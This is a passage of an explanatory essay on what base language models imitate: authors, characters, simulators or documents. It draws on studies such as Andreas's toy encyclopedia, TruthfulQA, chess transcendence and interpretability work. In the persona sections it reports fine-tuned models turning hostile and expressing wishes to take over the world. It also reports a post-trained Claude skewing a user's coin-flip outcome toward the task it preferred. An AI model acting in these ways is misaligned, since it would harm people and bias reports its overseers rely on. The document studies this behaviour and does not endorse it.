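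A network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so in practice it is hard for it to learn sensible continuations for prompts it has seen and arbitrary ones for prompts it hasn't. Models also predict held-out web pages well, although nearly all the long prefixes in those pages are new to them. This shows only that models extend what they learned to more pages of the same kind. An article reporting the 2024 election is a different case, because nobody could have written one in 2023.

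The right continuation then depends on how one words the objective:

| Wording of the objective | Trump's running mate in the passage |
|---|---|
| Predict the next word | JD Vance, as in the reports that people later wrote |
| Predict the next word of typical web text from before 2024 | Anyone whom a forecast, a rumour or a piece of fiction might have named |
| Predict the next word of a document drawn from the training data | No answer, unless a training document happens to begin this way |

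The last wording is closest to what developers do, and it is the only one that leaves the question open. One can accept this and say that there is a fact about what Llama's loss would have been if Meta had added the passage to its training data, but no fact about how well Llama met its objective on text it never trained on.

It may be more useful to ask what kind of model this training tends to produce. A reasonable rule of thumb is to ask which prediction about its training text the model's apparent knowledge and reasoning ability would support. For example, Llama had learned about Trump's earlier running mate and other prominent Republicans, so Pence and DeSantis were both sensible guesses for a later running mate.

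### Text without a writer's intent

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data, using statistics about how they combine and without reference to meaning. A human writer has something to communicate and a reader in mind, while the model has only processed text. Bender told the University of Washington that such a model produces seemingly coherent text but "has no communicative intent". On this view, any meaning comes from readers, who are used to finding a person behind the words.

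This fits the first election sample quite well, since Llama's output repeated the candidates from 2016. The sample was a poor political forecast, because Pence had broken with Trump and run against him in 2023.

Describing a model as a next-token predictor puts no clear limit on what it can do. Predicting text well might require a network to work out a great deal about the world, and we can't tell from the training task alone how much it has worked out. The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* calls the emphasis on next-token prediction a confusion of levels. It argues that on the level where an AI predicts tokens, a person also predicts the next piece of sense data, and nobody takes that as a full description of human thought.

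Tests of a model's output are unlikely to settle whether the parrot account is right about meaning and intent. But the account also suggests that a model tracks patterns of words and little else, which can be tested.

### Writers with beliefs and goals

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that models do track something else. People write because they believe certain things and want certain things, and these beliefs and desires lead to an intention to communicate, which leads to a text. The probability of a text U is then a sum over everything that could have led to it:

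p(U) = Σ p(B, D) × p(I | B, D) × p(U | I)

B stands for the writer's beliefs, D for their desires and I for their intention. This has the same form as the earlier formula for a bare question, with states of mind in place of kinds of page. A model that predicts the rest of a text well should therefore infer something about who wrote the beginning.

Unlike the parrot account, this one yields definite predictions about new prompts. Andreas imagines a text that begins by introducing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few training documents defend this belief, so the model has to infer what else a person who held it would believe.

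To test the idea on a small scale, Andreas wrote a program that generated an encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements. A third of the articles came from authors who believed one set of statements, a third from authors who believed another set, and a third from authors who believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. No article named its author. Andreas then trained a small network to predict the next token in these articles.

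The network's own articles were consistent with the first type of author 31% of the time and with the second type 33% of the time. The other 36% mixed statements from both sets. These shares are close to the original thirds, so each article usually reflected one author's beliefs. A simple classifier could also identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal values at the fifth token.

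That figure is about as high as it could be. If the two sets are the same size, don't overlap, and contain statements of one token each, a perfect reasoner would misjudge only the articles whose author believes everything but happens to draw the first five statements from a single set. Authors who believe everything wrote a third of the articles, and the chance of such a draw is 2/32, so the reasoner would be wrong 1/48 of the time and right 97.9% of the time.

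Andreas then set the network's starting values to the average for articles by the first type of author. The network wrote that author's statements 89% of the time. This shows that the network not only contains information about the author but also uses it when it writes.

Real documents are less tidy. Several people may have edited a Wikipedia article, and a product page often has no author in any interesting sense. Andreas acknowledges that some training text comes from automatic processes without intentions. Models also lose track of the supposed author, as when one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models wrote about a person who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, then said that the mother always used to make it for them. (This was an instruction-trained version, so it is only indirect evidence about base models.)

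The account does not imply that the model itself believes anything. Andreas notes that the toy network's articles contradicted one another, and that it makes no sense to ask which statements the network as a whole believed.

### Roles that nobody chose in advance

A dialogue has more than one speaker, so "the author" is an awkward name for what a model imitates when it continues a dialogue. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggest thinking in terms of characters instead. They mainly discuss base models that receive a transcript as a prompt and continue it with what the character might say.

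The character the model plays can change during a conversation. If a user writes as if in a love story, the model may produce the lines of a rejected lover. If the user writes as if in science fiction, it may play an AI that threatens people. Training text contains many examples of both. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that such outbursts do not reveal what the base model is like, because it has no "true authentic voice".

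Role play also explains some confident errors. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup may state that France are the champions, as a well-informed person would have done before that final. The model made the same kind of mistake in the election passage, except that Karpathy's prompt was about an event the training text could not have covered.

Shanahan and colleagues think that a model is less like an actor who knows the part before going on stage than like an improviser. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks some yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object is. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits all its previous answers. If it had picked an object at the start, it would name the same one every time.

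If eight objects still fit and are equally likely, a model that chooses only at the end will name a different object on seven of eight retries, on average. Shanahan and colleagues say that the model holds the possible objects, and its possible characters, in "superposition", meaning a probability distribution over them. They take no position on whether the network contains a separate representation of each character.

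Asvin G. and Lindsey found that their post-trained model, unlike the base model, seemed to settle on a topic in advance. This complicates the idea that the model never commits itself, and the comparison to an improviser may therefore fit base models better than the chatbots people normally use.

Shanahan and colleagues combine role play with a broader idea that they credit to Janus, a pseudonymous writer who published it in 2022. On this view, the model and the sampling program together form a simulator, and the characters are things it simulates. The simulator is like the laws of physics, which govern a person taking an exam but don't contain the answers. It has no goals, so it can produce a villain, the villain's victim and the weather without favouring any of them.

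The simulator view covers text without characters better than role play does. It also suggests that a model handles a new prompt by applying the rule it has learned for how text develops from one moment to the next. But many rules could fit the training text equally well and give different results for new prompts. Text also leaves out most of what made a writer choose the next word. Calling the model a simulator therefore doesn't settle whether Llama simulated American politics or articles about American politics, though Pence's return to the ticket makes more sense if it simulated articles.

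### When predicting is harder than writing

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, objects to describing the task as imitation at all. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The person who made the list only had to multiply the primes, but a model has to factor the product to predict the primes that follow it.

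For example, multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 takes a few seconds. Finding 89 from 8,633 is harder, and when the primes have several hundred digits, no known method is fast enough on an ordinary computer. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 21 two-digit primes would have a loss of log 21, or about 3.0 nats, on the first factor, while a model that could factor the product would have almost none.

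The order of the numbers matters, because if each line gave the two primes before the product, the model would only need to multiply. A system that only had to write realistic lines could also avoid factoring, by choosing products whose factors it already knew, but a predictor has to use the product that the training text supplies.

Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists run an experiment and then write down the result, but the model has to predict the result from the description of the experiment. News reports describe events that nobody foresaw. A writer may spend hours on a passage that the model must predict one token at a time.

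Yudkowsky applies this to mistakes as well. Someone who knew you well enough could predict which errors you would make without being prone to them, just as an actress who spells well can play a bad speller.

In reviews published with the essay, readers question how much follows from this. One accepts that GPT models train on a prediction task but points out that the title is about the models themselves. A network trained on a task may learn something else, and may do the task badly. Another notes that people also face many tasks they can't perform perfectly, such as chess, so it isn't unusual for a task to exceed human ability.

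The training loss seems to keep rewarding better predictions even after a model reaches human ability. This does not show that any given model has passed that point, or that its internal workings resemble a predictor's more than an imitator's. When a document gives a product and then its prime factors, a model that can't factor the product does best by spreading its probability over several primes. Sampling then often produces a wrong line that the original author would never have written.

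### Characters that later training selects

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, extend the idea of role play to post-training in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that pre-training teaches a model to predict many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and AI systems, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic describes the Assistant before post-training as "pure roleplay", so the account largely agrees with Shanahan and colleagues about base models.

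The view that a model imitates characters makes the distinctive prediction that each example in further training should make the model more like the sort of character who would give that reply. In a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues, training a model to write insecure code on simple programming tasks also led it to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. This broader change disappeared when the user's messages in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code.

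Bayes' rule shows why the request could make such a difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant has a 1% chance of being malicious and is otherwise helpful. A malicious programmer inserts a security flaw 90% of the time, and a helpful one does so by accident 1% of the time. After one flawed program, the probability of malice rises to 48%, and after two it reaches 99%. If the user asked for the flaw, both kinds of programmer would insert it at about the same rate, so the probability of malice would stay close to 1%.

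Marks and colleagues discuss a strict version of this reasoning, in which fine-tuning only updates such probabilities. They consider it somewhat too strong for the evidence. They cite work in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning, which would involve more than selecting a persona.

The account is also hard to refute. Models have ranked 9.11 above 9.9, an odd mistake for someone otherwise good at mathematics. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the model's limited ability to portray the Assistant, as a novelist with a poor grasp of physics might write a physicist badly. They may be right, but almost any output fits an account that attributes humanlike behaviour to the character and strange behaviour to its author, the model. They say they don't know how complete the account is, or whether a model might also have goals that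 belong to no persona.

### Mistakes that fit the prompt

If a model infers what kind of text or writer it is continuing, it should sometimes give worse answers than it could. An early test was TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans built from questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong, such as questions about urban legends and popular misconceptions. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, larger models gave wrong answers more often than smaller ones.

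The researchers then changed the text before the questions. One version presented the answers as the careful work of a Professor Smith, and another contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Neither included any facts about the test questions. Andreas gives the approximate results:

| Text before the question | Truthful answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary questions and answers | 38% |
| Professor Smith's careful answers | 58% |
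| Conspiracy theories and pseudoscience | Under 20% |

The model had evidently learned many correct answers that it didn't give with the ordinary prompt. But 42% of its answers were still not truthful when it answered as Professor Smith, so the choice of speaker accounts for only part of the problem.

OpenAI reported a similar effect in 2021 for Codex, a GPT model with further training on public code. When the prompt contained code with subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it did after correct examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Larger models are probably better at detecting that a file is buggy. The more recent experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which naming 4chan or Fact Monster changed a model's score on the same questions, seems to show the same effect on a smaller scale.

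These results count against the idea that a base model has one fixed set of opinions that it always expresses. They don't help much in choosing among the accounts described here, because conspiracy theories are more likely to follow other conspiracy theories whether the model imitates word patterns, authors, characters or pages. Yudkowsky's predictor would also reproduce the errors, because they are what comes next in the text.

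### Better than every player in the data

In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang and colleagues used chess to test whether a model trained on weak performers can do better than all of them. They trained models on games between players rated below a set limit. The model limited to players rated up to 1,000 reached a rating of about 1,500 when it chose its moves at a temperature close to zero.

Suppose 40% of weak players find the best move in a position, and the other 60% divide evenly among six different mistakes. A model that matches these players gives the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 10%. At temperature 1 it plays the best move as often as they do, and at temperature 0 it plays it every time. If the same is true of most positions, and each player finds the best move only 40% of the time, the model makes far fewer mistakes than any of them.

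Sampling at a low temperature works like a majority vote among the players. It cancels mistakes that differ from person to person but makes shared mistakes more frequent. If 60% of the players make the same mistake in a position, the model at temperature 0 will make it every time. The gain also depends on how varied the players are. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not play better than those players, and they linked this to less variety in the games.

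This result is a problem for any account in which the model picks one person in its training data and continues as that person, because nobody in the data played at 1,500. It is easy to explain if the model has learned the combined statistics of many players' moves, as in the parrot account. It is also compatible with a simulator that can produce players who never existed.

At temperature 1, the chess model imitates its training text, including the mistakes. It improves because a sampling rule removes most of those mistakes, which doesn't show that it has stopped imitating the text. The result also doesn't confirm Yudkowsky's argument, which is about the abilities a model would need to predict the text better, because the chess model can win without predicting weak play unusually well.

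### Looking for authors inside the network

Researchers can also examine a network's internal values directly. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 internal values distinguished positive from negative film reviews with 92% accuracy. When the researchers held this value high or low, the network wrote positive or negative reviews. Andreas presents this as an example of a model representing an author's intention.

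But in a review, the author's attitude and the tone of the text are almost the same, so the value could represent either one. Separating them would require text in which they differ, such as a cruel speech that a kind novelist wrote for a villain.

Wang and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-4o models that had turned hostile after narrow training. They found one internal feature with a particularly strong effect, and raising or lowering it made the models more or less hostile. In pre-training documents, the same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. This suggests that the network represents who is speaking, not just who wrote the page. But GPT-4o is post-trained, so this result alone can't show that the base model used the feature in the same way.

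Lu and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence. In the activations of post-trained models, they found a direction that runs from the Assistant at one end to characters unlike it at the other, with helpful, professional human characters near the Assistant's end. The same direction exists in the base versions of these models, where it appears to represent humans of that type. Post-training therefore seems to have reused a distinction among characters that the models had already learned.

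Base models also represent properties that belong to the text as a whole. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B that respond to how much a text resembles a story. They defined this resemblance as the average of the text's ratings on three features: characters who act and experience things, a clear sequence of events, and a world that a reader can imagine.

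The researchers searched among features that a separate tool, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from each network's internal values. In Llama, they found 1,211 features, about 0.1% of the total, that were more active the more story-like a text was. They then switched these features off and measured the loss on 394 short texts that people had rated.

| Model | Correlation between story rating and rise in loss | The same for random features |
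|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.04 |

Switching off the chosen features hurt predictions much more on stories than on other texts. Switching off random features did not have this effect. Without the chosen features, Gemma and Llama also generated text that was less like a story, and they scored lower on choosing the right ending for a story. Their scores on an elementary science test did not drop by a comparable amount.

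This is good evidence that a base model uses information about the kind of text it is continuing, but it provides little support for any particular view of authors or characters. The link to the researchers' theory of stories was also only partial, because the automatic descriptions of the features were noisy and some referred to grammar.

These studies make the weakest version of the parrot account hard to maintain, because the networks track properties that extend over a whole text and use them to choose words. The studies don't show that one kind of property is more basic than the others. In a novel, a good prediction may depend on the genre, the author's style and the intentions of whichever character is speaking, and a network could represent all three. Marks and colleagues caution that what a model learned from human text may be easier to interpret with current tools than what it learned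 in post-training, which would make personas look more important than they are.

### A notebook and a coin flip

Two small tests by Marks and colleagues are more revealing, because the text falls outside an assistant's reply. In the first, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please write me a poem about cats." without the usual chat template. The model closed the quotation mark, added several brackets and wrote the settings of a Jupyter notebook (a file format for code and notes), including a Python version number.

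Software writes those lines when someone saves a notebook. No character would say them, and no person would normally type them. It is natural to say that the model continued a file in which the request was one piece of text. An account based only on authors' beliefs or on roles explains little about such a case, whereas "it imitates documents" describes it exactly. This is only one example, but it is striking because Claude Opus 4.6 has had extensive training as an assistant.

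In the second test, which was for preferences, the researchers wrote a user's message that promised one task if a coin came up heads and another if it came up tails, then stopped just before the result. One task was among those Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers, such as a simple probability problem, and the other was among those it least prefers, such as planning to poison a city's water. They tried 50 combinations and measured the model's probabilities for "heads" and "tails".

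The base version of the model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%, as expected in a text about a fair coin. The post-trained version favoured the result that led to the task it preferred. In one example, it gave heads 88% and tails 1%.

The base model's result supports Shanahan and colleagues' claim that the simulator has no preferences of its own, at least about these tasks. The post-trained model's result is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which all preferences belong to the Assistant, because the user was the one reporting the coin flip. Perhaps the Assistant's character influences the lines the model writes for other speakers, or perhaps post-training gave the model a preference that isn't tied to any character. The probabilities alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.
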